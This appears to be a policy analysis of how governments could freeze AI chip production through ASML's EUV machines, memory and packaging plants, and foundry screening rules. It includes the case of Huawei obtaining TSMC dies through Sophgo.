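Nikon and Canon dominated lithography before EUV, and the idea of EUV lithography came from Japan. Hiroo Kinoshita of the telephone company NTT presented the first EUV images in 1986. In the 1990s three American national laboratories worked on the technology with a consortium of private companies. Nikon, Canon, ASML and the American firm Silicon Valley Group all sought licences to the results. The American side refused the Japanese companies but gave ASML access, and ASML bought Silicon Valley Group in 2001.

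Exclusion from the American research only partly explains why Japan's toolmakers lost out, because Japan ran two large EUV programmes of its own and Nikon built trial machines. The technology stayed unprofitable for so long that only a company with patient customers could carry on. ASML's first prototype, in 2006, took 23 hours to print one wafer. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML and promised €1.38 billion for its research. Nikon and Canon gave up, and ASML shipped its first EUV machine for high-volume production in 2018. The company says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years.

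Mass production thus came 32 years after the first images and 12 years after the first prototype. A country starting now could be faster, because it would know that the method works and could hire people who have built the machines. China has reportedly built a prototype by copying parts of older ASML machines, but Ahn thinks China is unlikely to have a production machine within a decade.

### Refusing new machines

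ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and plans about 65 for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). In its July results, ASML (2026) announced 30% more capacity for 2027, which would mean roughly 85 machines, and said it was investigating another 30% for 2028, which would mean roughly 110. The company now expects even this expansion to fall short of demand.

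The best public count of installed EUV machines comes from a document that ASML circulated in Washington in 2026. Bloomberg reviewed the document for a story that Hindustan Times ran as *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it’s concerned China may have top chip*. The document lists 314 machines in operation, 26 that their owners have decommissioned, and none in China. A ban on sales from the start of 2027 would deprive the industry of about 195 machines over two years, compared with an existing fleet of somewhat more than 314.

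The effect on AI chips would be much smaller at first. Suppose a processor has 20 layers that need EUV and each machine exposes 1,000 wafers a day, as EUV machines did around 2022. Twenty machines, about 6% of the fleet, could then complete 1,000 wafers a day. A wafer fits about 60 processors the size of an H100, so those machines could in principle supply 22 million processors a year before losses from faulty chips. Memory makers also need EUV machines for high-bandwidth memory, and shortages of memory or packaging might hold production far below that level. Even so, chipmakers could move plenty of EUV capacity from phones to AI if governments stopped only the sale of new machines.

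A ban on sales would also leave ASML free to upgrade machines it has already sold. It has already improved machines in its customers' fabs, and the full version of the NXE:3800E prints 37% more wafers an hour than the previous model. Tom's Hardware notes that upgrades can add capacity considerably faster than new machines or new fabs. An agreement meant to hold EUV capacity constant would therefore have to cover upgrades.

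### Withdrawing parts and service

A government that wanted existing production to fall could order ASML to stop servicing the machines, whose owners depend on it for spare parts, software and specialist engineers. The software sets each exposure and corrects for errors in earlier ones, and ASML says chipmakers could not print the smallest features without it. Service and upgrades, for older machines as well as EUV, brought in €8.2 billion of ASML's €32.7 billion in sales in 2025 (ASML, 2026).

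It is uncertain how soon output would fall, because nobody has published a test of running an EUV fab without ASML's help. The most direct evidence is a May 2024 Bloomberg report, which the Bangkok Post ran as *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said the machines "quickly stop working" without ASML's spare parts, but did not say whether that meant days or months.

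In one set of measurements, the collector mirror lost about 10% of its reflectivity in two weeks. If that continued without cleaning or replacement, the light would halve in about three months and fall to a quarter after six. After a year only 6% would remain, yet according to another source, collectors are usually replaced once a year, so either maintenance crews restore the mirror between replacements or newer mirrors last longer. As a rough estimate, output would probably decline over several months to a year from this cause alone, and sooner if a part without a spare failed.

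EUV machines often break down even with full support from ASML. Over two weeks, a machine may need more than seven hours of planned maintenance, and faults can bring the total lost time to more than a day. Some customers, including TSMC, do part of the routine maintenance themselves under joint service contracts. Without ASML's support, they could ration their spare parts, take components from idle machines and reserve the most reliable machines for the most valuable chips. If they prioritized AI processors, production of those could stay steady while production of phone chips collapsed.

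Fabs would keep finishing chips for a while after lithography stopped, because a wafer can take up to six months to pass through production and some wafers would already have all their EUV layers.

Withdrawing service would affect immersion DUV machines less than EUV machines. Their light sources give steady output for up to a year, and used equipment is widely traded. ASML estimates that about 95% of all the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Nearly all machines of one model from the early 1990s still run, although ASML had to redesign some of their electronics. There is already a dispute over whether governments may forbid servicing. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would ban it for existing machines in China, according to Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China*.

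### Is the pause button already built?

PauseAI goes further and argues that ASML can switch its machines off. On its supply chain page, the group mentions remote kill switches, intended mainly for use if Taiwan is invaded, and concludes that "in some important ways, the Pause button is already built". It also acknowledges on the same page that no pause button exists yet.

The evidence for the switch comes from the same Bloomberg report. Two unnamed people said that ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could disable TSMC's EUV machines remotely. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. Later articles added little. *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024) said it was unclear how the shutdown would work, and repeated Bloomberg's explanation that ASML could trigger it through a software update during maintenance. TNW (2024)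 guessed that the millions of lines of code in ASML's machines might include a kill switch. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, had told CNN that a military invasion would leave its factory "non-operable", but he attributed this to its dependence on foreign materials, spare parts and software.

A remote shutdown is therefore plausible, but ASML has not publicly confirmed that it can do this. In its 2026 document, the company claimed that it can automatically detect a lost connection or abnormal behaviour in any EUV machine, and that customers cannot move a machine without its help. Neither claim shows that ASML can disable a machine remotely. A fab that expected a shutdown could disconnect its machines and refuse further updates. ASML would notice, but its remaining option would be to withhold parts and engineers.

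Even a reliable switch would be a poor way to pause AI. It would reportedly work only on EUV machines, and chipmakers can produce powerful AI hardware without them. TSMC made the A100, which OpenAI used to train GPT-4, with a 7 nm process that used only DUV. The switch would also stop production of phone and laptop processors.

The switch would also add little while governments cooperate. If Taiwan agreed to a production freeze, it could order TSMC to stop. Remote disabling would matter if a government left the agreement and seized the country's fabs, much as in the invasion scenario Bloomberg described. It could then lengthen breakout time, unless the government had prepared for it. PauseAI is right that ASML has unusual power over machines it has already sold, but that power seems to lie more in its ability as a supplier to let the equipment decay than in a remote switch.

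ASML's records might be more useful for monitored production. The company knows of a few hundred machines, tracks them electronically and takes part in every move, so inspectors would start with something close to a complete register. But Bloomberg's report also shows that a government may have little trust in ASML's records. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML's executives in 2026 that one of the machines might be in China. Other American officials alleged that ASML had shipped EUV components there, but declined to show their evidence. ASML denied both claims. If an allied government doubts the company's count, a rival government would want to inspect the machines itself.

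### Other ways to print a chip

A pause that relied on EUV could fail if someone found another way to print fine patterns. Several firms outside China are trying, but chipmakers' behaviour is good evidence that none has yet produced a substitute suitable for volume production. In October 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that customers were placing orders with ASML for 2028 and asking about 2030. They have also accepted higher prices on new machines because they have no alternative for advanced lithography.

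Nanoimprint lithography has come furthest as a commercial product. It presses a patterned stamp into the resist and needs neither EUV light nor projection mirrors. Canon put such a machine on sale in 2023, with a claimed minimum line width of 14 nm, and delivered one to a research institute in Texas the following year. At that line width, resolution need not be the problem, but physical contact can damage the stamp or leave particles on the wafer, and each layer must line up with those below it to within a few nanometres. Memory chips are a more likely use than large AI processors because they contain spare cells and so tolerate some defects.

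Electron beams can draw even finer lines, and manufacturers already use them to make the masks for EUV machines. But they are slow, because a beam draws the pattern piece by piece. The Dutch company Mapper tried to speed this up with thousands of parallel beams but went bankrupt in 2018, after which ASML bought its patents.

A government might tolerate production too slow for any company. Ten thousand processors would fill about 170 wafers if every chip worked. With 20 critical layers and, as a guess, two days to write each layer on one wafer, 20 machines would need about eleven months. Real yields would be much lower, and nobody has made a modern AI processor this way, but the example suggests slow methods deserve attention if a small number of chips is enough to violate an agreement.

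X-rays have shorter wavelengths than EUV and could print finer features. In October 2025, Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, announced that it had used X-rays from a particle accelerator to match the resolution of ASML's best machines, and released images of test patterns. Making working processors is much harder than printing test patterns, because it requires printing dozens of layers in exact alignment, at high speed and with few defects. Substrate said it aimed to start mass production in 2028.

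Other developers would use an accelerator to make ordinary EUV light. The American company xLight is working on a free-electron laser, which produces light by sending fast electrons through a series of magnets, and the US government agreed in December 2025 to invest up to $150 million in the company. The laser would replace the tin source but still depend on ASML's scanners and Zeiss's mirrors, so most of the monopoly would remain. In the longer term, a very powerful source could help a rival with inferior mirrors, because enough light would remain even if more were lost at each of the eleven reflections.

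## Production data on chip, memory and packaging plants

A ban on new lithography machines would work slowly, so a freeze meant to take effect within months would have to stop the logic fabs, which make the processors, or the plants that supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. Stopping the logic fabs would disrupt phone and computer makers far more, because they rely heavily on those fabs and hardly at all on the HBM and packaging plants.

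### Who makes the parts

TSMC has about 90% of the world's capacity for chips at 5 nm and below, the nodes that leading AI accelerators use. Epoch AI, a research group, allows for a range of 85% to 95% in its *Methodology* for estimating chip supply, because the figure analysts usually cite may include older 7 nm capacity. TSMC's share of AI accelerators is higher. According to a market analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), every leading AI chip passes through TSMC's factories, although Chinese foundries make some accelerators for their own market.

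AI chips are still a small part of what these factories produce. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC sold about 3.4 million wafers at the 3 nm and 5 nm nodes in 2025, based on TSMC's published revenue for each node and an assumed price of $17,500 to $20,000 a wafer. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates slightly lower numbers for 3 nm. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest American designers of AI chips, took between 10% and 12% of advanced logic that year, depending on the Epoch publication.

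At the start of 2026, only one of TSMC's leading-edge fabs outside Taiwan was in volume production, in Arizona. Its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, makes specialised chips on older processes, as will the one under construction in Dresden. TSMC's newest node, 2 nm, is in production at Hsinchu and Kaohsiung in Taiwan, according to the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

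TSMC also dominates advanced packaging. It publishes no capacity figures for its CoWoS packaging, but industry reports collected by Epoch put it at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. The reports forecast 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026. The market researcher TrendForce forecasts 120,000 to 140,000, according to techsoda (2026) in *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*. The four American designers took roughly nine-tenths of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025.

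Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. They don't report HBM sales consistently, so their market shares are uncertain. Micron sold nearly $2 billion of HBM in its fiscal quarter to August 2025. Epoch estimates that the market was then worth about $8 billion to $9.5 billion a quarter, which would give Micron between a fifth and a quarter of it and the Korean companies nearly all the rest. This is only a rough check, because Epoch's market total relies on another firm's estimates of market share.

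South Korea could thus stop production of most of the world's AI accelerators without help from Taiwan or the Netherlands. Its position is likely to last, since Samsung and SK Hynix are both expanding at home. The Korea Herald reports that Samsung has ordered about 20 EUV machines for a fab in Pyeongtaek, while SK Hynix has committed 11.9 trillion won to machines for Cheongju and Yongin, with HBM among the expected uses.

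### Which part limits output in 2026

The number of accelerators that the industry can make in a year is the smallest of three quantities:

yearly output = min(processors from logic wafers, packages from CoWoS wafers, sets of memory from HBM supply)

Nvidia's B300, for example, has two large processor dies and eight stacks of HBM totaling 288 gigabytes. TSMC makes the dies on a process from its 5 nm family. If 10% of B300s failed during packaging, the failures would destroy the dies and memory inside them.

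In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC sold about 576,000 wafers from the 5 nm family, or 2.3 million a year at that rate. A wafer fits about 60 dies of this size. Epoch gives yields of 50% to 85% for advanced nodes. At 70%, a wafer has 42 good dies, enough for 21 two-die processors, and packaging losses reduce that to about 19.

If CoWoS packaging capacity grows steadily from 70,000 wafers a month to 100,000 during 2026, the midpoints of Epoch's ranges, the year's total is about 1.03 million wafers. A B300's memory stacks each measure 11 by 11 millimetres, and its GPU dies are each close to the largest area a lithography machine can expose, so together they cover about 2,700 square millimetres. Allowing for gaps and the wafer's round edge, roughly 16 packages fit on a wafer, of which 14.4 work on average.

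Memory supply is the hardest to estimate because Epoch AI measures it in dollars. Epoch puts the component cost of an H200, an older Nvidia accelerator with 141 gigabytes of HBM, at $3,480. It estimates that memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% to 63% over 2024 and 2025. These figures suggest a price of around $14 a gigabyte, so a B300 needs about $4,000 of memory, or $4,500 allowing for packaging losses. The whole market was worth $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, an annual rate of about $45 billion.

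| Input | Yearly supply | Needed for B300s | Possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 2.3 million wafers | One wafer for 19 | 44 million |
| Packaging | 1.03 million CoWoS wafers | One wafer for 14.4 | 15 million |
| Memory | $45 billion of HBM | $4,500 for each | 10 million |

In this example, memory runs out before packaging, but the size of the gap depends on how much HBM production has grown since 2025. If HBM output were 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, at unchanged prices, memory and packaging would run out together. With TrendForce's higher figure for packaging, HBM output would have to grow by about 75% for that to happen.

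The companies' behaviour also suggests that memory is the main limit. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory has been since. All three HBM suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch expects the shortage to continue through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the EUV machines in them. Nvidia's supplier commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to October 2026, mainly because of long-term memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

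Packaging is still a problem, however. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in July that packaging supply was tight enough to limit his customers' growth (TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026)). Logic supply is getting tighter too, as Nvidia's new Rubin accelerators move to 3 nm. TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to make more 3 nm wafers.

If an agreement capped production instead of ending it, its effect would depend on whether it restricted the scarcest part. If governments halved the number of wafers from TSMC's 5 nm lines, Nvidia could outbid phone makers for the rest, and the supply of accelerators might not fall. A 10% cut in HBM would reduce AI chip production by close to 10%, as long as memory is the scarcest part. Makers might partly offset the cut by putting less memory in each accelerator, but that would make the chips less useful for large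 models.

### How soon deliveries would fall

An order to stop making memory or packages would affect deliveries after about two months. Epoch AI assumes that an accelerator enters packaging, where its memory is attached, about eight weeks before it is sold. The range is 6 to 10 weeks for packaging and 8 to 16 weeks for memory. Accelerators already past this stage could still be finished and sold unless the order covered them too.

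Stocks of spare memory would not keep accelerator production going for long. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Under Epoch's central assumptions, $1.4 billion of this was HBM, about half of the materials intended for accelerators. At the rate Nvidia used HBM in late 2025, that would have lasted about two weeks. Memory makers may have more in stock, so an order that stopped only memory production would take longer to work than one that also stopped shipments.

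A halt at the logic fabs could take effect much more slowly. Epoch assumes 10 weeks between finishing a wafer and selling the accelerator, and a wafer can take up to six months to pass through the fab. If governments only banned starting new wafers, the last accelerators could leave the factories about eight months later. Freezing every wafer on the production line would cut this to the 10 weeks needed for wafers already finished, plus however long customers' stocks lasted.

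Nvidia also had $8.8 billion of finished products in January, valued at production cost. That would last around four weeks at the rate of sales in the quarter to October 2026, when its costs were about $29 billion. Its stocks have probably grown since January along with its sales. The stocks included about 700,000 H200s, which Nvidia reportedly intended to sell to Chinese customers once the US government allowed it. The rules of a freeze would have to specify what happens to such chips, because they have been made but are not yet in any data centre.

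Stockpiles of unfinished parts could also shorten breakout time. If governments stopped packaging but let the fabs continue, unpackaged processors would pile up, and a government that left the agreement could package them within a couple of months if it had the memory. Stopping only memory production would have a similar effect. To keep breakout time long, an agreement would therefore need to halt all three stages and account for the parts left between them.

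TSMC already collects some information that inspectors would want. Wei told analysts that the company checks the progress of customers' data centres, including their buildings, locations and racks, to make sure chips do not end up in storage. This could help governments match production with declared facilities. But TSMC does it to judge demand, and its customers have good reason to cooperate because they want more chips. It is therefore weak evidence that the same checks would catch a buyer who wanted to hide chips.

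### Plants outside Taiwan

TSMC's second Arizona fab should start volume production in the second half of 2027, and construction of a third has begun. In July 2026 the company raised its planned investment there by $100 billion, to $265 billion, and announced more 3 nm fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. By October it had about 20 factories under construction worldwide and was considering building in Texas, according to the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026).

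But Taiwan will remain the centre of production for years. TSMC told investors in July that it was building 13 leading-edge and packaging plants on the island. Its foreign fabs also lack a complete local supply chain. In January the company was still applying for permits to build its first packaging plant in Arizona, so processors made in Arizona had to go elsewhere for CoWoS packaging.

For a freeze that every major power supports, this expansion mainly means more places to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten are confident in a production halt because there are only a handful of fabs, packaging plants and HBM makers. Twenty more TSMC plants would make inspection more expensive, but they would have the same owner as the existing ones, and their host countries would be parties to the agreement.

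The expansion matters more if the United States later wants to leave the pause. Today it would need packaging from Taiwan and most of its memory from South Korea, and either government could refuse. Once Arizona has enough packaging capacity and Micron can make enough memory domestically, the United States could restart production by itself. Reopening a factory would take far less time than building one, so China would have good reason to insist on permanent inspectors in Arizona or on removing some of the equipment.

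Samsung and Intel could also undermine a freeze that covered only TSMC. If TSMC has 90% of capacity at 5 nm and below, its competitors could have processed about 380,000 wafers in 2025, roughly as many as the four American designers used for AI chips that year. Samsung also makes its own HBM. Replacing TSMC would still be difficult, because the two companies' yields may be lower and designers would have to adapt their chips to a different process. Wei says that changing foundries takes about five years, from learning the technology to full production. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but designers have continued to depend on TSMC during a severe shortage, which suggests that he is largely right.

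Advanced packaging may spread to other producers sooner than leading-edge chipmaking. Intel offers EMIB-T as an alternative to TSMC's CoWoS packaging, and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, welcomed it because his company could not meet demand. TSMC raised its CoWoS capacity by about 70% during 2025, from roughly 39,000 wafers a month to 66,000. A determined government could probably build a packaging line much faster than a leading-edge fab, so a halt that relied on packaging alone would be less durable than one that also covered processors.

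### What a halt would cost

TSMC could lose a fifth to a quarter of its revenue if governments stopped only AI accelerators. It reported that these chips made up a "high-teens percent" of its $122 billion revenue in 2025, or about $22 billion. Total revenue should grow by about 44% in 2026 (Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026)). If accelerator revenue grows at the 55% to 60% rate TSMC forecast in January, it will be about a fifth of the total. If it doubles, as Nvidia's data-centre sales have, it will be about a quarter.

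Higher figures for TSMC's dependence on AI usually come from its high-performance computing division, which earned 68% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That division also includes ordinary server and PC processors and network switch chips. Some of those chips go into AI data centres and would sell less well in a freeze, so TSMC would probably lose more of its revenue than the accelerator figure but much less than 68%.

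Nvidia would suffer far more. Its data-centre business brought in $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, about 93% of its revenue. This includes networking equipment and general-purpose processors, but customers buy most of them to go with accelerators. Nvidia forecast in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that revenue would grow about 70% in its next fiscal year, and called this outlook supply-constrained. Customers' own forecasts pointed to a doubling, according to SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026).

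Nvidia has promised its suppliers $390 billion, of which $203 billion is due in the next fiscal year. If a treaty made those purchases pointless, either Nvidia would pay for memory and wafers it did not need or its suppliers would lose income they had counted on when they built new plants. TSMC alone plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, much of it because of demand for AI. Governments would probably have to decide who would bear the loss before a freeze began, because the companies could otherwise spend years in court over it.

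Buyers of phones and PCs might benefit from a halt limited to accelerators. It would free at least a tenth of leading-edge logic capacity, and TSMC can already shift some production between its 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm lines. The gain in memory could be greater. HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, and it made up 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue in late 2024. Memory makers could switch some of that capacity back to ordinary DRAM, though this would take time. Wei has blamed rising component prices for part of the weakness in consumer markets.

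Closing the leading-edge fabs altogether would cause shortages of phones, laptops and servers within months. Chips at 7 nm and below made up 79% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than all four AI chip designers combined. Samsung and Intel together have only about a tenth of the capacity needed to replace TSMC.

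There is a strong argument for stopping AI production at the packaging and memory plants first. Almost all HBM and most CoWoS capacity already goes to AI, so a halt there would do little damage to other products, and it would take effect in about two months. The logic fabs could keep making phone and PC chips, provided that inspectors could recognise any AI processors among them before they went to an unmonitored packaging line.

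## Telling AI accelerators from other chips at the foundry

A freeze that spares phones and laptops needs a test that inspectors can apply to a chip's design, or to the bare die before it leaves the fab. Such a test is hard to devise, partly because gaming chips and AI chips are sometimes identical. Nvidia has sold the same die, the AD102, in both its RTX 4090 gaming card and its L40S data-centre card. An inspector at the fab could not have told which dies were for which card, because the differences arose only after the dies had left.

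Scher and colleagues call AI chips "easily differentiated" from others made by the same process, but they also acknowledge that a chip's function is hard to discern from the outside and that no bright line separates AI chips from the rest. These statements are compatible if they refer to different inspectors. An engineer with the design file and the finished package would recognise an H100 at once, but a guard looking at a bare die might not. The claim that AI chips are easy to differentiate also describes today's products, whose designers had no reason to disguise them.

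The draft treaty mostly avoids the problem in data centres by measuring a cluster's total computing capacity, whatever its chips are called. This doesn't help at a fab, where a die isn't yet part of any cluster.

### Physical markers and ways around them

Today's leading accelerators share several physical features, but each also appears in other chips, and a designer could avoid or hide most of them.

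| Marker | Other chips that have it | How a designer could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Large die | Gaming GPUs, server processors | Split the processor into smaller dies and join them in the package |
| Many transistors | Laptop processors: Apple's M3 Max has 92 billion, the H100 has 80 billion | Split the processor, or use more chips |
| Connections for HBM | Some processors for scientific computing | Put the connections on a separate die, or use ordinary graphics memory |
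| Matrix units | Phone processors, gaming GPUs | Present them as circuits for photos or graphics |
| Fast links to other chips | Server processors, network switches | Put the links on a separate die, or use standard server connections |
| Advanced packaging | Some server and network chips | Send the dies to a different packaging company |

Some of these changes require little sacrifice. Nvidia already builds the B300 from two dies, so a limit on die size alone would mainly encourage designers to use more dies per chip. Giving up HBM is a bigger sacrifice. The graphics memory in Nvidia's RTX 5090, its top gaming card when it came out in January 2025, moves data at about half the speed of an H100's HBM.

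Matrix units are probably the best single marker for an inspector who can see the design, because they fill much of an accelerator with a repeating pattern. A designer could leave some of them switched off in the declared product and turn them on later, so inspectors would have to count the units on the silicon rather than rely on its advertised speed.

The markers are more reliable in combination. A chip with large matrix units, HBM connections and fast links is almost certainly meant for AI or scientific computing. An accelerator designed to avoid all three would be slower and more expensive, so few companies would buy it, though a government might.

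### Total processing performance

US export rules reduce a chip's speed to one number, total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula multiplies by 2. Bit length is the size of the larger number being multiplied, and including it puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. Counted this way, 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip supports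 several precisions, the highest TPP counts. The calculation leaves out sparsity, a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero and often doubles the speed listed on a data sheet.

An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations a second with sparsity. Without sparsity the figure is 1,676 trillion, and the TPP is 1,676 × 4 = 6,704. Apple rates the AI circuits of its A17 Pro phone processor at 35 trillion operations a second. If those are 8-bit operations, the circuits' TPP is 280, less than 2% of an H100's.

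The main US threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. Phone processors fall far below it, but the RTX 5090 exceeds it by 40%. A chip not designed or marketed for data centres falls outside the controls only if its TPP is under 4,800. Data-centre chips face a second test based on performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a density of 5.92 or more is in the most tightly controlled category if its TPP is at least 1,600. This makes it harder to avoid the controls by splitting a fast processor into several smaller ones.

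A freeze that used the American threshold would therefore stop the best gaming cards. Raising the threshold to 10,000 would spare the RTX 5090, but chipmakers could then design accelerators with a TPP of 9,900 and sell more of them. Something similar happened after the United States set its first thresholds in October 2022. A year later the bureau tightened them because it had found uncontrolled chips that were nearly as good for training as the controlled ones.

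TPP overstates how useful gaming cards are for training because it doesn't count memory or the links between chips. But 38 RTX 5090s have slightly more TPP than 16 H100s, so the draft treaty would require monitoring of any building that held that many, including a gaming café. The United States now also applies a TPP threshold to whole data centres, though a much higher one. Under a November 2026 rule, suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will offer a total TPP above 12 million, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. That is the TPP of about 760 H100s.

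The main weakness of using TPP at the foundry is that it depends on reported figures. The American calculation uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims. Peak speed can't be determined from the die alone, because it depends partly on the chip's clock speed, which depends on voltage and cooling. A foundry may therefore have to rely on the customer's figure, even if the customer is dishonest.

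### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, then reportedly gave its designs to Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, which passed them to TSMC (TechSpot). TSMC made the dies on a 7 nm process in 2023 and 2024, apparently believing they were Sophgo's own.

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, exposed the arrangement when it opened Huawei's Ascend 910B processor and found a die made by TSMC. According to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*, TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied any direct business link with Huawei and sent TSMC a report to clear its name (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*).

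By then TSMC had made nearly three million dies, according to an estimate by Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, reported in heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up* gives a lower figure, enough for about a million processors with two dies each. The House Select Committee on China (2026) cites an estimate that Sophgo's wafers were worth about $500 million. At three million dies, that is roughly $170 each, or $10,000 for a wafer with 60 good ones. That is a believable price at 7 nm, so the higher count and the revenue estimate are at least consistent.

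The United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, according to Verdict. A few months later, two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the case. American rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, or about $1 billion in this case. The largest fine for deliveries to Huawei at that point was the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate paid in 2023. In August 2026 the House committee still described TSMC's penalty as potential, and added that TSMC had cut ties with other firms over similar concerns.

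The dies remained useful to Huawei long after TSMC stopped making them. In October 2025, TechInsights reported finding them in several samples of a newer processor, the Ascend 910C, along with older high-bandwidth memory (Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025)).

The case is strong evidence against relying on customers' declarations. TSMC was well placed to notice the deception because it had made Huawei's original Ascend 910 before the ban, and Sophgo's chip closely resembled it. Comparing new designs with old ones might have exposed the order before production began. The teardown also shows that an outside laboratory can reliably identify a die by examining it, but in this case the laboratory got one only after TSMC had delivered an enormous number of them.

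### The foundry due-diligence rule

US guidance to foundries from October 2023 treated a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a probable AI chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance thresholds. A customer could order a die just under the transistor limit and have another company combine it with other dies in a faster product. Even a foundry that did its own packaging might not know what it was making, because some contracts could forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and performance is hard to judge from that file.

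The January 2025 rule therefore begins with the node and the approximate number of transistors, which a manufacturer can check for itself. A foundry or packaging company that wants to export a logic chip made at 16 or 14 nm or below must presume that the chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres, and needs a licence unless the chip qualifies for one of three exemptions.

The broadest exemption depends on who designed the chip. The rule lists 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon and Apple. Other designers from Taiwan and allied countries can qualify as "authorized" if they give the foundry information about themselves and their products. The foundry must report this information to the US government every quarter. It also fills in a questionnaire about each of these customers, including whether anyone appears to be overpaying.

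The other exemptions depend on the finished package. Either the foundry must package the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, or one of 24 approved companies must package it. The packager must attest that the whole package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The manufacturer estimates a chip's transistor count by multiplying the area of its die by the greatest number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. TSMC's 7 nm process fits about 90 million, so the limit of 30 billion transistors corresponds to a die of about 330 square millimetres. Huawei's die was larger. The estimate is deliberately high. On a 5 nm process that fits about 140 million transistors per square millimetre, the estimate for an H100, with a die of 814 square millimetres, would be roughly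 114 billion, although the chip has 80 billion. In borderline cases, the manufacturer can get a better estimate from the design file.

Applying the limit to the whole package stops a designer from evading it by splitting a processor into smaller dies, as long as an honest packager joins them. A designer could still put many small packages on one circuit board, but the slower connections between packages would make the result less useful. The Sophgo order would probably have failed under this rule, because the company was Chinese, the node was 7 nm and the die was too large.

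The foundry rule's legal standing became uncertain a few months after it took effect. Its worldwide licence requirement came from a separate measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce. In August 2026 the House Select Committee on China asked the department to confirm that the foundry rule still applied, although as far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed it throughout. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) considered it still in effect, and another firm, Pillsbury (2026), reported that even the AI Diffusion Rule remained law after a decision by Congress's audit office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave designers from allied countries until the end of 2026 to apply for approval, which a former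 Commerce official told S&P Global preserved the status quo for them.

The department has since largely settled the doubt with a stricter foundry rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The new rule keeps the presumption but stops most designers from China and other restricted countries from overcoming it, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). These designers can no longer use a low transistor count to show that a chip falls outside the presumption.

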